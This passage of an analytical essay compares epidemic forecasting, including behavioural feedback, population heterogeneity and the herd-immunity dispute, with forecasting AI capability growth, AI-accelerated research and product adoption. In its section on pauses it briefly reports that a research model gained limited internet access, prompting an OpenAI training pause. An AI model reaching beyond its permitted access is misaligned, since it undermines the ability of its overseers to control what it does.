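All this assumes that people react at once. Deaths follow infections by weeks, so by the time the death count alarms people, infections are far above the plateau level. People then sharply reduce contact with others, infections collapse, caution fades, and another wave begins. In Cochrane's simulation, each wave was smaller than the last. Weitz and colleagues varied the average hospital stay before death from 7 days to 28, and the waves grew larger as the delay lengthened.

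Atkeson (2021), in *Behavior and the Dynamics of Epidemics*, modeled the US epidemic with and without the feedback. Without it, daily deaths peaked at over 30,000, at least ten times the real first peak, and the epidemic was over within nine months. The model with feedback matched the first year of deaths quite well, and its epidemic lasted two and a half years. Before accounting for vaccines, the final death tolls were much closer, at 1.5 million without the feedback and 1.27 million with it. When Atkeson added a vaccination campaign that protected half the population by July 2021, the toll with feedback fell to 672,000, because caution had postponed many deaths until a vaccine could prevent them.

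The simple version of the feedback is wrong to treat people's response to deaths as constant. Weitz and colleagues compared deaths with Google's data on people's movements in 17 states, and in most of them people began moving around more before deaths had peaked. They suggest that people grew tired of distancing but kept other habits, such as wearing masks. To explain the large winter wave, Atkeson also had to assume that the response weakened. A forecaster who had measured α correctly in the spring of 2020 would therefore have forecast too low a plateau for the winter.

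### What goes wrong when a model leaves behaviour out

A model that ignores behaviour change can match an epidemic's early growth and still overshoot later. Eksin, Paarporn and Weitz (2019), in *Systematic biases in disease forecasting*, compared a plain SIR model with one in which people reduce contacts as cases mount. The outbreaks started at nearly the same speed, but the one with behaviour change ended with far fewer cases. Eksin and colleagues also corrected both models with each new observation, using a standard method called a Kalman filter. The plain model still forecast badly, while the other recovered from its early errors.

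How many infections people avoid depends on what they react to. If they react only to current deaths, their caution fades as deaths fall, and the outbreak can't end until the susceptible share is below 1/R0. With an R0 of 2.5, at least 60% of people must catch the disease, compared with 89% in the plain SIR model. If they react to total deaths so far, they stay cautious and the outbreak can end much sooner.

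Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, measured the errors on real data. They took daily COVID-19 deaths from 1 March to 1 July 2020 in 19 US states and the District of Columbia, and fitted four SEIRD models to each place. One model kept transmission constant. The other three reduced it as the number of deaths per day, m, increased, with a response strength ζ that they estimated separately for each place:

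| Model | Transmission multiplied by | Example: ζ = 0.05, 10 deaths a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential | e^(−ζm) | 0.61 |
| Rational | 1/(1 + ζm) | 0.67 |
| Mixed | e^(−ζm)/(1 + ζm) | 0.40 |

Each behavioural model fitted the deaths better than the constant one in at least 18 of the 20 places. Deaths typically rose fast and declined slowly, but the constant model's curves fell too quickly after the peak. A model with an extra adjustable number usually fits better, so Pant and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how strongly the data support one model over another and tend to penalise needless flexibility. A value of 1 means the data support both models equally. The Bayes factors for the mixed model over the constant one ranged from 3.7 in New Jersey to more than 11,000 in the District of Columbia, except in Iowa (0.51) and New York (0.02), where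 the data supported the constant model more.

In all 20 places, the constant model gave a lower R0 than the mixed model, by a median of 1.26 (range 0.15 to 2.67), but implied that a larger share of people would eventually be infected, by a median of 2.96 percentage points (range 0.64 to 7.87).

Although a more contagious virus normally infects more people, a behavioural model can estimate a higher R0 than a constant-rate model and still predict fewer infections. A constant transmission rate has to fit both the steep rise in March and the slow decline after the peak, so the estimate is a compromise between them. A behavioural model can start with a high rate that falls as people become more cautious. Suppose the constant model gives an R0 of 2, which implies that 80% of people are eventually infected. A behavioural model with an R0 of 3.26 would imply 96% if nobody reacted, but caution could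 lower that to as little as 69%. A final size of 77%, three points below the constant model's, is therefore quite possible.

Pant and colleagues then generated artificial death counts from behavioural models based on Massachusetts, with known parameters, and added a little noise. The constant model again underestimated R0 and overestimated the final size, and both errors grew as the response strengthened. Bad data can't explain these errors, because the researchers had produced the data themselves.

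They also proved that, for a given R0, caution can never increase the final size. Let a be the share of people infected by the end. Dividing the equation for susceptible people by S and adding up over the whole epidemic gives, when transmission is constant,

ln(1 − a) + R0 × a = 0

If caution lowers transmission at any time, the left-hand side can't be negative. With an R0 of 2, it is 0.20 at a = 70%, zero at about 80% and −0.50 at 90%. It is negative for every value of a above the constant model's final size, so the final size in a cautious population can't exceed the constant model's.

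The proof holds for any response that only reduces transmission, but only when the models being compared have the same R0. The fitted models had different values of R0, so the proof doesn't show which should have the larger final size. Pant and colleagues therefore go too far when they call both errors an inevitable mathematical consequence of ignoring behaviour. The evidence that the two errors occur together comes from the 20 fits and the artificial data.

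Nobody knows the true R0 or final size in the 20 places, so the real data show only that the models disagree. New Yorkers changed their behaviour a great deal, but deaths there fell about as fast as they had risen, without the long tail that these models produce when the response is strong. The selection rules also excluded places where deaths levelled off after the peak, which is the pattern expected from behavioural feedback. The fits used the whole first wave, so they don't show that a forecaster working in March would have underestimated R0.

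### Which models forecast better at long range

A better fit to past deaths doesn't guarantee better forecasts. In *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022) examined 490,210 forecasts of weekly US deaths, made up to 20 weeks ahead with 61 models in the CDC's collection. For the first few weeks, curve fits and machine learning were more accurate than compartmental models that continued from their own simulated past, but beyond four or five weeks they were less accurate. Compartmental models that modellers had reset to match the latest data before projecting forward did best on average at both short and long range.

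The better models might have had other advantages, so Rahmandad and colleagues built a simple one to test each feature. Their SEIRb model has four compartments, an adjustment for weather, and transmission that falls as people perceive more risk. In the model, people can react faster to rising deaths than to falling ones. They fitted it on 46 dates, using only data available up to each date, and it beat the median of all the models' forecasts. Without the behavioural response, it did worse than that median and most individual models. Resetting the model to current data helped only for about the first eight weeks.

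Rahmandad and colleagues built SEIRb afterwards and admit that hindsight probably helped. The forecasts end in March 2021, before vaccination and the Delta variant had changed the trend in deaths. Because the states' epidemics moved together, a model that happened to get the autumn of 2020 right could look accurate in dozens of states.

The same study explains why a forecast of no change did surprisingly well. If Re rises above 1, people become more careful, and if it falls well below 1, they relax. Re therefore tends to return to 1, which keeps deaths roughly constant. Forecasters who repeated last week's number unknowingly relied on this plateau.

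It is harder to say which behavioural model to use. Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, tested three of them on the first wave in nine places, from London to Jakarta, forecasting four weeks ahead. The scores give each model's typical error relative to a no-change forecast, so lower is better:

| How the model represents behaviour | Relative error |
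| --- | --- |
| A separate compartment for cautious people | 0.64 |
| Google data on people's movements | 0.67 |
| Transmission that falls with reported deaths | 0.83 |

No model performed best everywhere. The movement data were misleading in Bogotá and in Gauteng, South Africa, where people stayed at home early in 2020 because of the global alarm while local cases kept rising. Models that fitted the deaths similarly well could also give different estimates of R0. For Santiago de Chile, the estimate was 4.2 from the model with movement data, and 1.9 and 1.8 from the other two.

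Including behaviour doesn't always improve a forecast. Hong, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, compared a behavioural model with a seasonal SEIR model over 60 and 90 days. The behavioural model's error was 31% to 56% lower in Texas, Arizona and California. In Colorado, its error was slightly lower at 60 days and slightly higher at 90, because the seasons alone were enough to produce the next wave there.

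### Forecasts that change their own outcome

People also react to forecasts. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* (Record and Pershing, 2020) presents an SIR model in which people adjust their contacts to the predicted peak. In their example, reacting to current infections lowered the peak by about 8%, and reacting to the forecast lowered it by about 12%. Exaggerated forecasts lowered it further, while forecasts that were too low made the peak higher. If people were slow to react, the forecast made almost no difference.

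Suppose an outbreak would kill 1,000 people if nobody reacted, and that publishing a forecast of F deaths changes the toll to 1,000 × e^(−F/500). If the forecaster publishes 1,000, only 135 people die and the forecast looks far too high. If the forecaster publishes 135, people take fewer precautions and 763 die. The only accurate forecast is 426, and the forecaster can't find it without knowing how people will react.

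A forecast is self-defeating if people respond to it by preventing the outcome it predicted, and such a forecast may do more good than an accurate one. Record and Pershing point out that the US and UK took significant national action only after Imperial College had published its projections, although signs of the epidemic were also widespread by then. But forecasters who exaggerate on purpose risk losing the trust that makes people listen to them.

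An AI forecast can make itself more or less likely to come true. If investors believe that progress will be fast, they may pay for the computing power that makes it fast. If a government believes the same forecast, it may impose limits that slow progress and make the forecast wrong. Most forecasters have too little influence for this to matter. Those who advise governments or large investors should say whether their forecasts account for how people will react to them. Otherwise, if a forecast turns out wrong, nobody can tell whether it was badly made or prompted people to change the outcome.

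### Responses that slow AI progress

Regulation, limits on computing power and pauses could all slow the growth of AI capability. Their overall effect depends on how much they slow progress, how soon they start and how many companies they cover.

OpenAI provides a small example. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company describes a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. At the 110-day doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found for time horizons, eleven days is a tenth of a doubling. If the pause delayed the whole trend by eleven days, horizons on any later date would be lower by

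1 − 2^(−11/110) = 6.7%

This is much smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's horizon, so it wouldn't show up in METR's data. It is probably also an overestimate, because one company's pause doesn't delay its competitors, and the company's staff could have used the time to prepare experiments or improve code.

A single pause lowers the level of the trend but doesn't change its slope. Pauses would have to recur to do that. If every doubling included an eleven-day pause, the doubling time would rise from 110 days to 121, and the horizon after two years would be 34% lower than without the pauses. Even that is a weak response compared with the one to COVID-19, when people halted growth by bringing Re down from 2.5 to 1. For AI growth to halt too, progress at every leading company would have to slow further as capability rose, until it stopped.

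A fixed limit on computing power might not be enough, because in Cotra's model algorithms would keep improving under it, though more slowly. If labour and computing power matter equally, cutting computing power for experiments to a quarter would halve the rate at which researchers find improvements. Companies would also have more reason to look for efficient algorithms. Atkeson describes a similar offset in epidemics, where people relax their own precautions when public measures bring cases down.

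Regulation can also come late. If a law takes two years to pass and enforce, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in that time at the current rate. In an epidemic, a delayed response produces waves, because infections fall once people react. AI capability wouldn't fall in the same way, since companies would keep the models and methods they already had. Late regulation would instead pause growth, which would resume from the same level when the regulation was lifted.

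### Responses that speed AI progress up

Better models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for the computing power and researchers that produce the next models. This has been going on for years, so a trend fitted to past models already includes its effect. Anyone who extends the trend assumes that spending will keep growing much as it has, and the main risk is that it won't.

AI systems that help with AI research are a newer source of feedback. METR staff studied this feedback at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Scores on their main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast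 since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

More broadly, METR concludes that, on tasks with clear specifications, Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. When METR included models from all developers, the multiple was only 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, which could exaggerate the later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

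The cause is less certain than the speed-up. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence on the cause. If 80% is right, Anthropic would now be improving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, and AI multiplies that rate by about 1.6. More computing power, more staff or a better training method could also produce the same curve, much as three models of behaviour could fit the same deaths in Santiago.

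Staff opinion doesn't settle the question. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the small sample, coarse questions and framing of the company's survey on how employees used its model. METR also objected that the report's argument overlooked substantial acceleration before AI could automate research completely. Outsiders can't weigh the explanations themselves either, because parts of METR's later assessment are redacted.

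METR's public time horizons suggest a smaller acceleration. Anthropic's factor of 1.9 would shorten January's 131-day doubling time to 69 days, but Kinniment and colleagues found about 110. The comparison is rough, because the two estimates use different tasks and periods, and Anthropic's internal progress may not yet have reached public models. Still, after one year, a 69-day doubling time would give horizons about four times as long as a 110-day one, so applying Anthropic's figure to the whole field would require further evidence.

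Forecasters can also count the same acceleration twice. AI was already helping researchers build the models behind the 110-day figure, so dividing 110 days by 1.9 would add help that the measured slope already includes. The forecast should rise above the exponential only if AI's contribution is still growing.

A growing contribution would shorten each doubling, and a growing brake would lengthen it. The table starts from a 27-hour horizon, with the first doubling taking 110 days. The percentages are only for illustration:

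| Each doubling takes | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% longer than the last | 217 hours | 1,090 hours |
| 5% longer | 239 hours | 1,580 hours |
| The same time | 269 hours | 2,690 hours |
| 5% less time | 313 hours | 6,270 hours |
| 10% less time | 383 hours | 35,000 hours |

After one year the highest forecast is less than twice the lowest, but after two years it is 32 times the lowest, and most of that range lies above the exponential. The trend in the bottom row can't continue for long. If every doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doubling times add up to 1,100 days, so the formula gives an infinite horizon after about three years. Something would have to slow progress before then, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments.

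Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report as finding no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.) The lack of an observed bottleneck is some evidence for the lower rows of the table, but a bottleneck may not appear until research speeds up further. Mowshowitz also notes that the companies could choose to stop.

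### Which way to adjust the forecast

The standard correction to an epidemic trend is downward, because people become more cautious as deaths rise, and their caution is strong enough to stop the rise. For AI capability at the end of 2026, the balance of evidence favors an upward correction. METR has measured an acceleration and thinks AI is probably causing most of it, while OpenAI's eleven-day pause would lower the trend by 7% at most.

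Epidemics and AI also need different naive forecasts. Repeating last week's deaths works for epidemics because Re tends to return to 1. No known mechanism pulls the growth of AI capability back to zero, so the naive forecast for AI should assume that the growth rate stays the same. That is a reasonable central forecast for the next few months, without adjusting for feedback. Over a year or two, I would keep it as the median and widen the range more on the upper side than the lower.

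The downward correction would become right again if pauses grew longer or more frequent as models improved, much as caution increases when an epidemic worsens. The pauses would also have to bind every company near the frontier, because otherwise the companies that hadn't paused would continue the trend. A fall in spending on computing power could unintentionally have the same effect. Forecasters can track all of these changes as they happen, and a run of pauses that each lasted months would justify lengthening the doubling time before the slowdown appeared in METR's measurements.

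## Allowing for differences between people and between tasks

A model that includes both immunity and caution can still overshoot if it treats everyone as average. Some people catch a virus more easily than others, and some meet far more people. In 2020, several research groups argued that standard models overestimated how many people COVID-19 would infect because they ignored these differences, which epidemiologists call heterogeneity. The argument was sound, but some corrections were so large that the forecasts came out too low. AI forecasters face a related problem because AI systems do much better on some tasks than on others, and benchmarks mostly contain the tasks they do well.

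### Why the most susceptible people catch a virus first

In a town of 1,000 people, 200 might be highly susceptible and 800 fairly resistant, with susceptibilities of 4 and 0.25, so that the average is 1. The small group has 80% of the town's total susceptibility, so the first infection has an 80% chance of occurring there. Of the first 100 people to catch the virus, about 76 belong to the small group. The 900 people not yet infected have an average susceptibility of 0.77. The number of susceptible people has fallen by 10%, but their total susceptibility has fallen by 31%, and the effective reproduction number falls with the total.

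Modellers often describe susceptibility with a gamma distribution, a flexible curve that can put everyone near the average or give a few people very high values. The coefficient of variation, CV, is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and measures how much people differ. After a cumulative exposure Λ, a person with susceptibility x has escaped infection with probability e^(−xΛ). Averaging this over the gamma distribution gives the share still susceptible:

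S = (1 + CV² × Λ)^(−1/CV²)

The average susceptibility of the people who have escaped is 1/(1 + CV² × Λ), which is the same as S^(CV²). Multiplying the number of people left by their average susceptibility gives

Re = R0 × S × S^(CV²) = R0 × S^(1 + CV²)

The herd immunity threshold is the share of people who must be immune for cases to start falling without any change in behaviour. Setting Re to 1 gives

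threshold = 1 − (1/R0)^(1/(1 + CV²))

With an R0 of 3, the threshold and the final size of the epidemic depend heavily on CV:

| CV | Susceptibility held by the most susceptible fifth | Herd immunity threshold | Eventually infected if nobody reacts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 67% | 94% |
| 1 | 52% | 42% | 67% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 33% |

If the true CV is 2, a model with no differences between people overestimates the final number of infections almost threefold. Early growth is the same in all three rows, so forecasters can't detect this error from the first weeks of data.

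The threshold also depends on how people differ. People with many contacts are more likely both to catch the virus and to pass it on, so when people differ in contacts, CV² in the formula becomes 2CV². The thresholds for CVs of 1 and 2 then drop to 31% and 11%. Differences in infectiousness alone don't change the threshold, because people who shed a lot of virus don't catch it any sooner. Random vaccination still has to protect 67% of people, because it doesn't reach the most susceptible first.

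Differences in caution are harder to allow for, because a wider gap between cautious people and everyone else can raise or lower the number of infections, depending on how many people are cautious.

Some well-known models already included part of this correction. Report 9 simulated households, schools and workplaces, which is why it projected that 81% of people would be infected in its no-response scenario, rather than the 88% that a simple SIR model gives with the same R0.

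### The herd-immunity dispute

In spring 2020, Gomes, Corder and colleagues circulated *Individual variation in susceptibility or exposure to SARS-CoV-2 lowers the herd immunity threshold*. They put the threshold at 10 to 20%, compared with 60 to 70% for a uniform population, and suggested that some places might already be close to it.

Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020) reached a much higher figure in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity to SARS-CoV-2*. They divided people into six age groups and three levels of social activity. Half the population had normal activity, a quarter had half as much and a quarter had twice as much. With an R0 of 2.5, the threshold was 43% instead of the standard 60%. They presented this as an illustration, not as a best estimate.

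The two groups disagreed about how much people differ, but they mostly agreed on the mathematics. Britton and colleagues' activity levels have a CV of 0.48. Putting that into the gamma formula for contacts gives a threshold of 46%, the same as their own model gives without the age groups.

Gomes and colleagues estimated the CV by fitting their model to the course of outbreaks. They had to estimate the effect of social distancing from the same data, and the two are hard to separate. With an R0 of 3, once 10% of people have been infected, Re is 2.70 if everyone is alike and 1.77 if the CV is 2. But a uniform population that cut its contacts by a third would also have an Re of about 1.8. Both explanations fit the same slowdown, but immunity among the most susceptible people would keep Re down until it waned, whereas distancing would do so only until people resumed their contacts. A forecaster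 who mistakes distancing for heterogeneity will therefore wrongly conclude that the epidemic is nearly over.

Later waves showed that the lowest thresholds were wrong, at least as predictions. A state survey in the spring of 2020 found antibodies in about a fifth of New York City's residents, the top of Gomes and colleagues' range, but the city had another wave that winter.

Manaus, Brazil, is a more dramatic but less clear example. Buss and colleagues estimated from blood donations that about three-quarters of its people had caught the virus by October 2020, yet a second wave overwhelmed its hospitals in January 2021. Sabino and colleagues proposed several explanations, including an overestimate of past infections, fading immunity, and new variants that could evade immunity or spread more easily. Three-quarters is above even the 67% threshold for a uniform population with an R0 of 3, so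 the second wave is not evidence against heterogeneity in particular. All of these thresholds apply only if immunity lasts and the virus stays the same.

Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues (2021) offered an explanation for what happened in New York in *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic, not herd immunity*. Some differences between people last for years, such as having a job that involves meeting the public, while others last for weeks. Someone who went to three parties in March might stay at home all summer while a neighbour becomes more sociable. A fast first wave infects the people who happen to be most active at the time, which slows the epidemic sharply. This protection weakens as people's social lives change and some of those who escaped infection become highly active.

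Under the gamma formula, with an R0 of 3 and a CV of 2, infecting 20% of people lowers Re to 3 × 0.8⁵ = 0.98, so cases fall. If only part of that variation lasts, leaving a CV of 1, Re later climbs back to 3 × 0.8² = 1.92 with the same people immune. These CVs are illustrative, but they show how a forecaster could correctly measure how much people differed in April and still badly underestimate winter infections.

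Tkachenko and colleagues had made much the same mistake. In a 2020 draft, they treated the differences as persistent and estimated that New York was close to its herd immunity threshold. In the published paper, they wrote that the city probably remained below it.

Gomes and colleagues kept their position, reporting in the 2022 version of their paper that their estimates for England and Scotland held up whether they fitted one wave or two. Heterogeneity lowers the threshold, but by how much is still uncertain. A forecaster needs a measure of the CV from outside the epidemic curve, such as a survey of people's contacts, and some evidence that the differences between people will last.

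### Why AI improves on checkable tasks first

AI companies train models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards its successes. For some tasks, a computer can easily check success by running a program's tests or checking the answer to a mathematics problem. As Newsroom America notes, reinforcement learning is harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as with the choice of a new research direction.

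People who build benchmarks also prefer tasks that a computer can score, since they need to run each model on every task many times. Automatic scoring therefore makes a task easy both to train on and to measure. Naam describes this as a selection bias towards cut-and-dried tasks, and Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify.

For example, Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points to five differences between METR's original suite and real work, all of which METR itself had listed. The tasks were scored automatically, and none involved dealing with other agents. Few penalised a single mistake or required careful use of a limited resource, and the environment rarely changed unless the AI changed it. METR also rated most tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". No model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues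 that METR should have made this its headline result.

That would have been a better guide to how well AI performs on real work, but not necessarily to how fast its performance improves. Kwa and colleagues found that success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves. But even the tasks in the messier half were scored automatically, so the comparison can't show how fast AI improves at work that only a person can judge.

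AI progress resembles an epidemic only in selection. A virus needs susceptible people to spread, so it slows down once it has infected the most susceptible. AI progress doesn't use up easy tasks in this way. One model learning to fix a bug doesn't make it harder for the next to learn to plan an experiment, and more computing power might help with both. The closest thing to depletion would be a shortage of checkable tasks that are still hard enough to train on.

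If models have solved 80 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, the remaining 20 are probably the hardest, so the score will rise more slowly even if the models keep improving at the same rate. The epidemic correction lowers a forecast because the people who are easiest to infect have already been infected. Applying it to AI capability as a whole would be a mistake, because the slowdown in the score comes from the benchmark running out of easy tasks.

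Instead, the forecaster needs to correct for the mix of tasks. Suppose an AI system succeeds on 90% of checkable tasks and 20% of judgment tasks. On a benchmark where 80% of tasks are checkable, it scores

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%

In a job with the opposite mix, it succeeds on

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%

The same system's success rate in the job is less than half its benchmark score, although its success rate on each type of task is the same in both. Raising its success rate on checkable tasks from 90% to 100% adds eight points to the benchmark score but only two to its success rate in the job.

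The mix of tasks in a job also limits how much AI can speed it up. If judgment takes a fifth of a researcher's time and AI does everything else instantly, the researcher can do five times as much work. If judgment takes four-fifths of the time, the researcher can do only 25% more.

### METR's tests of judgment

One of the judgment tasks in METR's November 2026 update was to design a new evaluation. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

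*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) adds a detail that makes the first result less bleak. A year earlier, METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, but now it rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". These ratings suggest that models improved a good deal over the year. A count of useful evaluations would have stayed at zero, because near misses add no more to it than hopeless attempts do.

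There is no good way to turn those ratings into a growth rate. "Clearly below" and "borderline above" are ordered, but nobody knows how far apart they are or how much a model must improve before its evaluations are routinely useful. The raters also work for one organisation with its own needs. Kinniment and colleagues could fit a doubling time to the checkable tasks, but there are too few judgment tasks to support much of a forecast. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the new tests and told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks.

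A forecaster should therefore not apply METR's 110-day doubling time to judgment, but should not assume that models' success at it will stay near zero either. That assumption would resemble the mistake forecasters made about New York, when they treated a difference they had measured over a few months as permanent. Evaluators might learn to score judgment well enough to train models on it, or models might improve at it without such training.

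### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

Naam's ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google depend on converting each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into a METR-style horizon at 80% success. Naam then divided that horizon by the horizon the model's developer reported for its own internal work.

The larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, compare the same internal figures with the best model from any company on 1 September 2026. They imply an internal horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 12 minutes at OpenAI. Faisal gives OpenAI's horizon as "an adjusted 16 minutes", so the starting figure also depends on the method.

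A large gap in horizons can amount to a modest delay. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons on internal work also doubled every 110 days, they would be about 18 months behind those on the benchmark. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would lengthen the delay.

The companies' own documents support the general claim that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities, but they also describe more progress than a horizon of a few minutes suggests. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

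OpenAI published a follow-up on 18 November with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which tracks how much researchers use agents, how they spend their time, and how much code and how many experiments they produce. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports how often agents completed tasks without human help. The first two rows below are OpenAI's estimates. The last two come from fitting METR's logistic formula to them, treating each band of task lengths as a single length in the middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours):

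| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This fit is crude because it uses only two points, but it gives the same 16 minutes that Faisal reports. It also shows how a system with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes can do some tasks that take days. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the agents still complete about a third of the tasks in the longer band.

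The apparent speed of progress depends heavily on the success rate chosen. In this fit, the 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew slowly from June to October is based on the 80% horizon. The 80% horizon is also less reliable in this fit, because estimating it requires extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of 16 minutes.

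Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a more cautious assessment of AI's effect on research. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but says some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. We would expect both findings if agents did the checkable parts of a project and people still did the rest.

### Objections to the comparison

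Naam's essay has an addendum on three objections, each of which affects the ratios differently: ECI might not be the ideal measure, some internal tasks might be impossible, and Anthropic might be far ahead of the other companies.

The conversion from ECI casts serious doubt on the ratio of 133. Naam's converted figure for the best model, 26.7 hours at 80% success, is almost the same as the 27 hours that METR measured in November at 50% success. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, METR's measurement implies an 80% horizon of about 4.5 to 7 hours, which is 23 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Success may fall at a different rate as tasks get longer in the new task suite, but Naam's lower ratio of 33 looks much more plausible than 133.

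The human times may not be comparable either. Witkin points out that METR's own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the people it hired when both worked on METR's code. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the project, a task that counts as an hour at OpenAI might count as most of a day on METR's scale, and much of the 33-fold gap would come from differences in how well people knew the project.

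The internal horizons of 9 to 16 minutes also lie within the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data, between about 2 and 30 minutes. If internal tasks follow the same pattern, a slight improvement could raise the 80% horizon from 12 minutes to 30, which would lower a ratio from 33 to 13.

Impossible tasks can greatly lower a measured horizon. Researchers may ask an agent to reproduce a result that was an error, or to fix something without access to the necessary files. If a fifth of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. Removing that fifth from the October figures raises the success rates to 58% and 44%, and the same logistic fit then gives an 80% horizon of 44 minutes instead of 16. A ratio of 33 would fall to about 12. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether a fifth is realistic. The objection also matters less to an employer who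 wants to know how often an agent will finish its work, because real jobs include impossible requests.

Differences between companies can't explain the ratio of 33, which compares each company's internal results with the benchmark horizon of a matching model. They could explain why the other ratio is four times higher, since the best model on 1 September may have come from a different company. A factor of four is two doublings, or a lead of about seven months. We don't know whether Anthropic's models also do better on its own internal work, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data and redacted key evidence from METR's assessment. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

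OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents between March and October, so the rise in success doesn't measure improvement in the models alone. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. If a team gave agents only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of them, overall success would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the models. If researchers had instead given agents harder tasks as the models improved, the figures would understate progress.

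Those two success rates also fit poorly with the division between checkable tasks and tasks that need judgment. A computer can test code for serving models, at least in part, yet agents did much worse on that work than on watching for problems in a training run. The tasks may have differed in length or how much background knowledge they required. A forecaster who has success rates for specific types of work should use them instead of the two broad categories.

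For OpenAI's research tasks, the 2.2-hour horizon at 50% success is a better starting point than METR's 27 hours. A year later, that horizon would be about 22 hours if it doubled every 110 days, or about 12 hours at the five-month rate in the October data. Starting from METR's 27 hours, the 110-day rate gives 269 hours. The lower forecasts still imply rapid progress, and they apply only to the kinds of task that OpenAI's researchers already choose to give to agents. Work that the researchers keep for themselves, such as deciding which ideas to pursue, needs a separate forecast with a much wider range.

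## Forecasting deployment

The use of an AI product often spreads from person to person. People hear about a chatbot from colleagues, firms copy their rivals, and the number of possible users is finite. AI capability doesn't spread from person to person, so forecasters of adoption can borrow more from epidemiology than forecasters of capability can, including almost the same equation.

### The Bass model

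Marketing researchers have forecast sales of new products since 1969 with a model by Frank Bass. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The factor 1 − F is the share who have yet to adopt, and each of them adopts at a rate of p + qF per year. The coefficient of innovation, p, covers reasons to adopt that don't depend on other users, such as advertising. The coefficient of imitation, q, is multiplied by F because a product with more users gets more recommendations. To get the number of people who have adopted, the forecaster multiplies F by the ceiling, m, which is the eventual number of adopters.

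With p at zero, the Bass model is the SIR model without recovery, with q in place of β and 1 − F in place of the susceptible share. A positive p acts like a constant risk of infection from outside the population. But an epidemic with an R0 below 1 dies out, while every product in the Bass model eventually reaches its whole market, so a forecaster who uses the model assumes from the start that the product will succeed.

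The model also assumes that nobody stops using the product. If p is 0.01, q is 0.4, and a tenth of users stop each year but can start again, use levels off at 76% of the market instead of 100%.

With the same p and q and no quitting, adoption goes like this:

| Years since launch | Adopted so far | Adopting per year | Share of new adoption due to imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1.5% | 33% |
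| 3 | 6% | 3.1% | 69% |
| 5 | 14% | 5.7% | 85% |
| 9 | 49% | 10.5% | 95% |
| 12 | 77% | 7.4% | 97% |
| 15 | 92% | 3.0% | 97% |

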